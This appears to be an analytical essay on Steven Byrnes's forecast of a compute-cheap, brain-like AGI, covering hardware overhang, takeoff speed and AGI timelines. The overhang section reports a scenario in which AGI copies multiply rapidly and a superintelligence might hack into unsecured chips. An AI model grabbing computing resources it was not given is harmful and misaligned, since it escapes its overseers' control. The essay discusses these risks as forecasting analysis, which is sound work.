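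Byrnes's estimate for an entire AGI, 2e22 FLOP, is close to the compute in the extrapolation. If a new method improved on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it could do with 2e22 FLOP what a transformer does with about 7e24, which is a third of the compute used for GPT-4. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the resulting model would cost about $20,000. It would be excellent for that price, but slightly worse than GPT-4. Byrnes's claim therefore requires a method with abilities that LLMs lack at any scale, and past reductions in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance are not evidence for or against the existence of such a method.

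### Whether someone would have found it already

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes associates AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the objection that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it, because the rewards are enormous and many capable people are looking. On this view, large sudden advances happen mainly where few people have tried. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed the rapid progress of computer Go to how little people had previously invested in it. Epoch AI similarly suggests that software innovations that would greatly improve performance without more compute are probably hard to find, or researchers would have found them by now. But Ho doesn't think theory can rule them out.

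Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, especially ones that people could have made years earlier. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (which has more of its weight in the part that hits the ball), and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time. They are weak evidence about AI, however, because people spend billions of dollars a year on AI and never spent nearly that much on improving suitcases.

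His comparison with mathematics is closer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would earn a million dollars and lasting fame, but mathematicians have failed to find one for over 160 years. The proof might still turn out to be short. He also mentions causal inference, which tries to tell causes from correlations and confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. These examples suggest that even a simple answer can take decades to find. A critic could reply that even a partly successful AI method would bring in income, unlike an unproved theorem. Companies would expect to profit from the early versions, which would draw in more researchers and make the final step smaller.

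Byrnes's best reply is that no one has explained how the cortex works, which shows that there is still something to discover. But researchers have failed to explain it for decades, which is some evidence that the discovery isn't near.

Byrnes also distinguishes improving a method from replacing it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two views of how machine learning advances. The first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that researchers soon get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. The second is that each method has a long series of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes mostly holds the first view. He thinks that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the adoption of a properly tuned transformer. If he is right,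 recent gains have been modest because transformers are close to their limit, and those gains are only weak evidence of what a different method could do.

In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that any long series of improvements to LLMs comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that brain-like AGI wouldn't share this dependence. This is plausible for data, since a system that learned mainly from its own experience would gain little from better-filtered web pages. It is less plausible for compute, because it assumes that the new method will need very little, which is the claim in dispute.

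Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support Byrnes. If most of the progress came from a change of architecture and a correction to how developers scaled it, the next large gain may well come from a new architecture too, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Their results also give a reason why people might have missed such an architecture. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than its rivals, in a small experiment.

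But Byrnes can't easily use that explanation. It applies to a method that shows its value only in very large training runs, which few companies can afford. His method would produce an AGI for roughly $20,000 of computation, which thousands of university groups and many individuals could afford. If such a method exists, it must have gone unfound for lack of ideas. Christiano's remark about Go helps Byrnes somewhat here, because most of the money in AI goes to improving LLMs and comparatively little to finding replacements. Flapping Airplanes, for example, has raised $180 million, less than half of what it cost to train Grok 4.

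## What happens if a cheap method meets a large stock of chips

Developers have spent years buying chips because LLMs improve with more compute. If someone finds a method that needs far less, developers will already have far more chips than they need to run it. Forecasters call such a stock of chips a hardware overhang. An overhang could speed up takeoff, the transition from AI of modest importance to AI far more capable than people.

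### From one copy to millions

A new kind of machine is usually scarce at first, because manufacturers have to build factories before they can make many. A trained AI system is a file, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy immediately. The number of copies that could run on the first day depends on how many chips exist and how much compute each copy uses, so an AGI that needs less compute could start with more copies.

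At 1e14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, a 20-year upbringing takes about 6e22 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, or about 8,000 such upbringings. To estimate the number of copies, suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, each performing 1e15 FLOP/s, which is about the top speed of an H100. (At the speed xAI achieved in practice, a cluster of this size could repeat Grok 4's training in 51 days.)

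| Compute needed to run one copy, FLOP/s | Copies on 200,000 chips, before losses |
|---|---|
| 1e14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 2,000,000 |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 200,000 |
| 1e17 (top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range) | 2,000 |
| 1e21 | none; one copy would need five such clusters |

The actual number of copies could be much lower. Chips rarely reach much more than half their top speed, which cuts the figure in the first row to about 1.1 million. Memory may cut it further, because copies that each learn from their own experience need separate storage for what they know, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The cluster could hold 1.6 million copies of 10 gigabytes each, but only 160,000 at 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised limit. If each copy also had to fetch a byte from memory for every operation, as Cannell's objection suggests, it would need about 30 H100s, and the cluster could run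 only about 6,700 copies. Even that would be a large research staff, since the copies could work day and night.

A small team wouldn't own the cluster, and renting it would cost $400,000 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour that the Grok 4 figures imply. But each chip is fast enough to run ten copies of the AGI, so each copy would cost 20 cents an hour. If a customer paid $50 for an hour of one copy's work, that would pay for 250 more copies to run for an hour. Lack of money would therefore not delay the expansion for long, although rents would rise as AGIs bid for chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that the first superintelligence might simply hack into unsecured chips.

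He expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs working at human speed. If each copy needs 1e14 FLOP/s, every hundred million copies would need 10 million chips of the kind assumed here.

### Thirty person-years of research

Byrnes describes a takeoff that starts late and requires little further research. He measures it from when the new method first does something impressive that seems related to AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market, to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over 0 to 2 years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years in two years. By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes LLMs will lead to superintelligence.

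The zero means that a single training run might pass both points, perhaps within a week. Byrnes expects researchers to have made training fast already, while the method still seemed irrelevant. He compares the method at that stage to probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters. Low costs would help keep the method obscure, because a team that doesn't need investors to pay for chips has little reason to sell an early version, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers.

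The resulting AI would still have things to learn, but it could learn them quickly. Byrnes imagines a million fast, telepathically connected copies of an enhanced version of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading, which would feel like months or years to them, they would understand it better than any human expert. A large stock of chips could provide that speed by running fewer copies faster. If enough chips could work on each copy at once, a cluster able to run 2 million copies at human speed could instead run 20,000 at 100 times human speed.

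None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving AI / difficulty of improving it

People who expect a sudden takeoff from LLMs usually think further progress is hard and getting harder, but that AIs doing research will make research effort grow even faster. Byrnes thinks progress will be easy once the right method exists. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of research in a year, while doing a million person-years in the same time would take a million researchers, most of them presumably AIs. He agrees that self-improvement could shorten the process, but thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be past the important step.

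We can therefore learn little about Byrnes's scenario from evidence about self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, which the economists consider too high but which would still imply an increase of only about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present to sustain acceleration, but is getting stronger. All of these estimates are compatible with Byrnes's scenario.

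### Learning from scratch

Byrnes expects so little work between the two points mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He also contrasts how LLMs and a brain-like AGI would learn. An LLM learns to produce the text that people would write, so it picks up useful abilities early, but he thinks this naturally limits it to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself, so he expects it to be useless for much longer but not to have that limit.

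His analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going well beyond it took little more. According to an estimate in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run.

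Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. An LLM trained on no grammatical language would not start producing one. He thinks early versions will lack whatever lets a system build up knowledge in this way, and that a system that has it will go past human level with more training and a little more research.

The gap is small partly because Byrnes starts measuring it when the new method becomes impressive. LLMs can already do a great deal, and a new method won't attract much attention until it does things they can't. As LLMs improve, the new method has to get closer to superintelligence before it counts as impressive. His prediction could therefore come true even if the method had taken decades to develop. The method would still surprise most people, but the world might already have very capable AI by then.

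### Weak early versions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in the comments on Byrnes's essay that progress will be more gradual. He says people will have weaker versions of the method before anyone has the complete one, and may combine them with LLMs. He thinks the first useful versions will probably need huge amounts of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

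The overhang supports Greenblatt's argument. Suppose an early version needs 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, both to learn and to run. Training it would take about 6e25 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and the 200,000 chips could run 2,000 copies. A tenfold improvement would allow 20,000 copies, and two more tenfold improvements would allow 2 million. The number of AGIs would rise in steps, starting while the method was still very inefficient. It would jump straight to 2 million only if nobody with a large cluster had used the method before it was nearly finished.

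Byrnes replies that the weaker versions will exist but won't impress anyone. He argues that many parts of the brain are essential to general intelligence, and that a system without them could only do things that LLMs can already do. He also doubts that developers could usefully add the parts to LLMs one at a time. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other learning methods and use them where they help.

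Another commenter objects that evolution works by small steps, and each step has to be useful. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them might be as capable as an unskilled worker, or very capable but extremely expensive. Finding the rest could take a long time. A third commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

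Each evolutionary step only had to be useful to an animal, which is a lower standard than being useful to a company that already has LLMs. A program as intelligent as a mouse wouldn't write better software than an LLM, but it could be valuable for controlling robots. Byrnes allows that an early version might earn money this way, though he doesn't expect that to make people see it as a path to AGI. However, seeing it as a better way to control robots would be enough for investors with large clusters to start training bigger versions.

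Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation. People learn partly by copying others, and a brain-like system might learn much faster if it also received 1e26 FLOP of training on the best human data. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks him what he means. Byrnes thinks it would be harder for her to understand if part of her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations.

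The history of computer Go gives each of them some support. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human games and became strong enough to beat top players. AlphaGo Zero then trained without human games and became stronger still. Imitation wasn't necessary, but it produced an impressive system earlier, and Greenblatt expects that to happen again.

### Years of tuning

Even a simple idea can take a long time to get working well. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research. He thinks progress will depend on how quickly people can reduce the compute a method needs from 1,000 times as much as the brain to about the same amount.

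Efficiency would have to improve 32-fold each year to close a thousandfold gap in two years, Byrnes's upper limit. At the threefold to tenfold a year that Ho has estimated for language models, closing the gap would take between three and a little over six years. Only the top of Scher's range for catching up, 60-fold a year, would be fast enough, but the first AGI would have no better model to copy.

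Byrnes replies that researchers who get stuck can turn to a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He expects these papers to supply the remaining tricks quickly once researchers understand the brain's method in outline. He also argues that researchers could run many experiments. In the 51 days it would take to repeat Grok 4's training, the 200,000 chips could put 8,000 different versions through a 20-year upbringing, while developers of large LLMs can do only a few full-size runs. The capacity for experiments seems a better reason to expect fast tuning than the papers, since neuroscientists have had most of those papers for years and still disagree about what the cortex computes.

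Byrnes also argues against a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Byrnes considers an objection in Christiano's style, that developers could use extra speed, size and copies before human level to make up for some other weakness, instead of adding them afterwards. He answers that a gradual takeoff needs a specific obstacle that takes years to remove and prevents superintelligence without preventing the method from doing impressive things, and he can't think of one.

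Greenblatt answers that low efficiency is such an obstacle. If a system needs 1,000 times too much compute, chips that could run 2 million copies of an efficient version can run only 2,000 copies of it. Those copies can do impressive things, but they can't do the work of 2 million. With a large stock of chips, developers could make up for the system's weaknesses in the way the objection describes without waiting for more hardware. Byrnes's reply works only if the early versions fail for lack of an idea that no amount of compute can replace.

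### What extra compute would buy

An overhang would also let developers train a more capable system instead of running more copies. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt measures the gain in capability in standard deviations of human ability. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above average ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above is roughly the best in the field.

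Greenblatt estimates that once AI can match top experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute will raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations and allow three times as many copies to run, each 25% faster. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He bases the estimate partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by a similar amount from one version to the next on programming and mathematics contests. AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, but this comes from a single run, which can make progress look too fast. He says his estimate has "huge error bars".

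Whether existing chips are enough depends on which of these figures is used. Suppose that 6e22 FLOP produces a system as capable as a skilled professional, two standard deviations above the median, and that a strongly superhuman system is 7.5 standard deviations above the median.

| Gain per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 standard deviations (AlphaGo Zero) | about 30- to 300-fold | 2e24 to 2e25 |
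| 1.2 standard deviations (Greenblatt's estimate) | about 38,000-fold | 2.4e27 |

The first row needs no more compute than GPT-4, so many companies could afford it. The second needs about five times as much as Grok 4, and the 8,000-fold overhang isn't enough. Developers would have to spend time building more data centres or improving the method. The second row may be too pessimistic, because Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 is based on the assumption that some of each improvement goes into speed and the number of copies.

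Greenblatt also points out that programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go. Byrnes replies that the older Go programs correspond to LLMs, which are already within the human range in many respects, and that the new method corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answers that, if this comparison holds, LLMs would do a substantial part of human work before the new method overtakes people, and the new method would use vast computing resources, as AlphaGo did for its time. That scenario is very different from one in which a small group surprises a world much like today's.

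Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about how powerful the eventual systems will be. When AI can fully automate AI research, Greenblatt expects one company to run the equivalent of 20,000 copies of an AI about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, each at 50 times human speed. Together they could do as much work as a million such researchers. His middle estimate for the following year is a millionfold increase in effective compute, which is very fast, though slower than the change in Byrnes's scenario.

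### Methods that pay off only at scale

The calculations so far assume that a better method is just as useful on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and the appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple models to show why this matters. In the first, the usual one:

C = A × T

Here C is the capability of AI, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A doubles C, whatever T is. The second model is an extreme case of dependence on scale:

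C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms increase C only until A reaches T, and after that C stays at T² until someone adds more compute. The table shows how much C grows in each model if A suddenly rises from 100 to 1,000,000.

| Model | Gain in C with T = 1,000 | Gain in C with T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C = A × T | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| C = min(A, T) × T | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |

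In the second model, the number of existing chips limits the jump. If developers have few chips, a brilliant discovery brings only a tenfold gain until they build more data centres, whereas with a thousand times as many chips they would get the full gain immediately. The limit depends on how far T exceeds A, so an overhang raises it.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern in past progress. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would need far more compute than anyone had, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, people or AIs might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Past dependence on scale would then be weak evidence of what researchers could find with a fixed number of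 chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reads Gundlach and colleagues as finding that algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when the actual growth in compute is included. With compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP, the improvement was only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. The note adds that the savings from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. It cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 1e22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 1e20 FLOP, and in both the saving rose with compute. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for a saving of about 2-fold at any scale.

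This evidence could mean that progress on existing chips will be slower than the historical record suggests, but Forethought explains that it could also support a higher estimate. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, the algorithms available at the next level may be much better than any found so far, and past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Large computers also make good ideas easier to notice. Someone who invented the transformer in 2026 and programmed it badly might still see it beat an LSTM by a factor of 100.

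Delay would also make such a discovery more disruptive. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the full 352-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for that year would have arrived at once. A method of this kind would therefore benefit from an overhang even though it needed a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows that such methods can also help a developer with limited hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the model's most important innovations work best at scale, yet its final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B.

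The method Byrnes predicts would reach human level on a handful of chips, so a cap on what existing hardware can do wouldn't prevent that. The cap might limit how far beyond human level the method could go, but he gives no scaling law for estimating this.

### Whether sooner means slower

In his 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used the overhang as an argument for developing AGI soon. He wrote that an earlier start would probably make takeoff slower, because less spare compute would have built up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it would grow 380-fold in five years. If today's stock could run 2 million AGIs, the stock five years from now could run 760 million.

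Byrnes's estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* imply that it was already too late to avoid an overhang, though he doesn't reply to Altman directly. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3e23 FLOP, five times what a brain running at 1e14 FLOP/s would use during a human upbringing. The gaming card he thinks could run an AGI went on sale in 2022. If he is right, the chips have been sufficient for years, and only the method is missing. If someone had found it in 2023, fewer copies of the AGI could have run at first, but the 30 person-years of research leading to superintelligence would have taken about as long.

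How much delay matters therefore depends on whether research or compute limits takeoff. If research is the limit, as Byrnes thinks, 380 times as many chips would change little before superintelligence but a great deal afterwards. If compute is the limit, those chips could let takeoff proceed without waiting for new data centres. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, they would add about three standard deviations of ability.

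Altman's argument also depends on which method succeeds. If LLMs become AGI, developers will already be using most of their chips to train and run LLMs, leaving little spare compute for a sudden jump. But if AGI needs a different method, every data centre that companies build to reach it sooner with LLMs will add to the overhang.

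## What cheaper AI would mean for timelines

Many people think AGI needs a new paradigm but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Some conclude that it is far off, because nobody has had the idea for the new paradigm yet. Others conclude that it could arrive in any year, because the necessary chips already exist and only the idea is missing.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay wrote that people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have succeeded, so it would be a relief if LLMs turned out to be the wrong method. Byrnes thinks they are the wrong method, but he isn't relieved.

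We can calculate how many years sooner AGI would arrive with a method that needs less compute, provided that a lack of compute is what is delaying it. If researchers are instead missing an idea, lower compute requirements would bring AGI closer only by making that idea easier to find.

### Forecasting from compute

The best-known forecast based on compute is Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which uses "biological anchors". As Epoch AI explains, Cotra's method treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Then she estimated when someone could afford that much compute.

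The anchors are biological quantities used to estimate how much compute is needed. One is the computation in a human lifetime, another is the computation in all of evolution, and several are based on training a neural network about the size of the brain. The estimates in this last group depend on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If the network runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, one attempt at a task takes 1e15 FLOP when the task lasts a second and 3e22 FLOP, over 30 million times as much, when it lasts a year. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all too low.

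Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

In a forecast like this, a method that needs less compute moves the date by:

years saved = orders of magnitude saved / orders of magnitude gained per year

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years, so a paradigm that needed a thousand times less compute would save about that long. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the same reduction saves only about 2.5 years.

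The growth rate of effective compute can affect timelines more than the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at 30 per cent a year but was 200 per cent according to later data. She had relied mainly on a study of how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built.

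Suppose compute in 2020 was 12 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Closing the gap would take about 22 years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. An error of that size in the growth rate moves the date by ten years, while a thousandfold error in the requirement moves it by only three to five. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which added AI's contribution to its own improvement, gave a median date of 2043. John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

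Other forecasts vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers it cites, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047.

### When there is already enough compute

The formula for years saved no longer applies once developers have more compute than the new method needs. Byrnes expects an AGI to need about 2e22 FLOP, and xAI used about 25,000 times that much on Grok 4 in 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have passed 2e22 FLOP in about 2019, so a forecast based only on compute and his estimate would have put AGI in that year. A requirement ten times lower would have moved the forecast to 2017, which is no more useful because both dates have passed without AGI.

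Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, begins his attack on Cotra's method with a similar case, Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he says put the arrival of strong AI around 2010. Christiano calls this an uncharitable reading in the comments on the essay. Moravec thought a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second, and expected that speed to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano thinks Moravec expected transformative AI between those dates. An RTX 4090 is already eight times as fast as Moravec's humanlike computer, but nobody knows how to make it do everything a person does.

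Yudkowsky has two objections to Cotra's forecast. He thinks the brain's computation is very weak evidence about when people will build AGI, because the compute an AGI needs depends on a method nobody has found. He also thinks her dates are too late, because if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. Alexander compares the kind of change Yudkowsky has in mind to the invention of the aeroplane, which people couldn't build in 1900 but could in 1920.

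Cotra allowed for breakthroughs that make an otherwise impossible amount of training feasible, but a growth rate represents them poorly. Shulman defends the emphasis on compute in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argues that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few, so compute probably explains more of the progress.

Christiano's figures for computer chess, in the same discussion, show why this is hard to settle. Someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less spending on compute by using modern software, or over 1,000 times less by using modern hardware, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But if the target is 2015 performance, software seems to matter far more, because the old programs can't make good use of modern amounts of compute.

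Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, suggests that each method improves with compute over a certain range, and that new methods mainly extend the range. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, asks why the relation between compute and performance should stay smooth from one method to a very different one. She has identified the main weakness of using compute to forecast a new paradigm. Even if the trend continues through several small changes of method, that doesn't show when someone will find a method as different as the one Byrnes expects.

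If the chips are sufficient, the date depends on the chance of discovery. The simplest model assumes the same chance, p, in every year:

chance of discovery within n years = 1 - (1 - p)^n

If the chance of discovery is 2.8 per cent a year, it is about 25 per cent within ten years and reaches 50 per cent after about 24. Doubling the yearly chance to 5.6 per cent raises the ten-year figure to about 44 per cent and halves the median wait to 12 years. This calculation doesn't include compute, so if a method that was thought to need 1e22 FLOP turned out to need 1e19, the date would change only if the saving made the method easier to discover.

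This model also shows how much Yudkowsky's second objection could matter. Suppose that Cotra's figures describe progress with existing methods, and that from 2020 there was also an independent 2.8 per cent chance each year of finding a new method that needs far less compute. The chance of transformative AI by 2031 rises from 10 to 34 per cent, and the median date moves from 2052 to about 2037. This calculation partly double-counts the breakthroughs that Cotra allowed for, but even a small yearly chance makes a large difference over decades. As Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no such breakthrough had happened by early 2026. Forecast timelines became shorter because deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected.

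### How long until the next breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander uses the dates of past breakthroughs to estimate how long the next one might take. His list includes neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). He treats these as branches of a family tree and asks where AGI would split from LLMs. LeCun, for example, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being LLMs. If he is right, the missing breakthrough might be about as large as the transformer.

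Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, the usual formula is:

chance of waiting more than x years = T / (T + x)

The first two rows below use Alexander's starting points. The third extends his method to an older one.

| Last breakthrough of comparable size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
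|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25 per cent chance of appearing within three to five years. That is about as soon as many people expect AGI from LLMs. He thinks the wait is probably shorter than Lindy's Law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

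The result depends heavily on where AGI splits from LLMs. Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning, but Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm. If that algorithm shares only the multi-layer perceptron with LLMs, the median date is 2085. The calculation also estimates when the next breakthrough of a given size will arrive, and that breakthrough needn't be the one that leads to AGI. The transformer was a very large one, and people still disagree about whether it will be enough for AGI. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to rule out a new paradigm by 2030, but the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that even the next transformer-sized breakthrough takes more than 27 years.

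Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would hardly interrupt progress. He says new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning compute into results. He argues that AI companies won't risk switching while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, the companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, find one that works, and continue from there. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If Alexander is right, the best forecast is to extrapolate from LLMs, whether or not LLMs become AGI.

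An estimate of a few months seems optimistic because it assumes that one of the existing proposals works. If the missing piece is the brain's learning method, companies might try every proposal and still not find it. And if a method needs only $20,000 of computation, a small group could develop it without the companies and without waiting for LLMs to stall.

Byrnes's guess, from mid-2025, is "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050. He points out that only five years passed between the first LLMs in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that much of that time went into building data centres and training experts. A new method could use both immediately. He doubts it will take less than five years, given how far researchers seem from the answer now, but he says nobody knows and it could take more than 25.

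A constant yearly chance of discovery doesn't fit Byrnes's guess well. The best fit is 7.7 per cent a year, which gives only a 53 per cent chance of a discovery between 5 and 25 years from the start, and a 33 per cent chance of an earlier one. The guess makes more sense if the chance is low now and rises as researchers work out more of how the brain learns.

### Cheap experiments and decades of failure

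Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggests that the chance of discovery may already have risen because some developers can now afford to test many different ideas at the scale of a human lifetime of computation. Until recently, hardly anyone could. The reader takes that scale to be roughly 3e23 FLOP. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expects the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes has raised would pay for 900 such runs at the 2025 price, or 6,000 at the expected price.

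The reader also mentions the growing investment in AI research, but doesn't think these reasons alone justify more than about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, equivalent to the 2.8 per cent a year used above. The success of LLMs would raise that chance, especially if a new method could build on them.

Sceptics answer that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for decades without finding it. The discovery-rate model gives a rough idea of how much weight this deserves. If the chance of discovery is 2.8 per cent a year, the chance of finding nothing in 40 years is 32 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the annual chance is 5.6 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about three times as likely as the higher.

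But perhaps the search had little chance of succeeding before researchers had enough compute to test their ideas. If only the seven years since 2019 count, the chance of finding nothing is 82 per cent at the lower rate and 67 per cent at the higher one, so the failure is very weak evidence about which rate is right.

How strongly the earlier decades of failure count against an early discovery therefore depends on what the search lacked. Byrnes thinks researchers will reach AGI by experimenting with toy models and publishing what they find. Toy models have been cheap for a long time. If they are enough to find the method, cheaper lifetime-scale runs won't help much, and the past failure counts more. If finding it takes many such runs, the past failure counts less, and the next ten years could be much more productive than the last forty.

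### Whether LLMs get there first

The search for a new method would matter much less to the date of AGI if LLMs became AGI on their own. METR, a research nonprofit, tracks their progress by estimating the length of tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. If the length doubled every five months, it would reach 170 hours, about a month of full-time work, in late 2027.

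Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, who wrote *AI 2027*, that AI systems would need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before they could begin seriously improving themselves. A system that can handle month-long tasks by METR's measure might manage only shorter ones in practice, because many real projects have no clear test of success.

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can now do if he had had to guess beforehand. He no longer says they will "plateau", because they may keep improving in many ways, as chess programs do. But he still thinks they will never match people's ability to spend months or years building new ideas on top of other new ideas.

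People invented language, mathematics and industry over thousands of years without anyone giving them the answers. He doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a data centre for the same length of time with no new training data, could do anything similar. They could keep new ideas in their context windows, but he thinks these hold too little, so the LLMs would have to store the ideas in their parameters.

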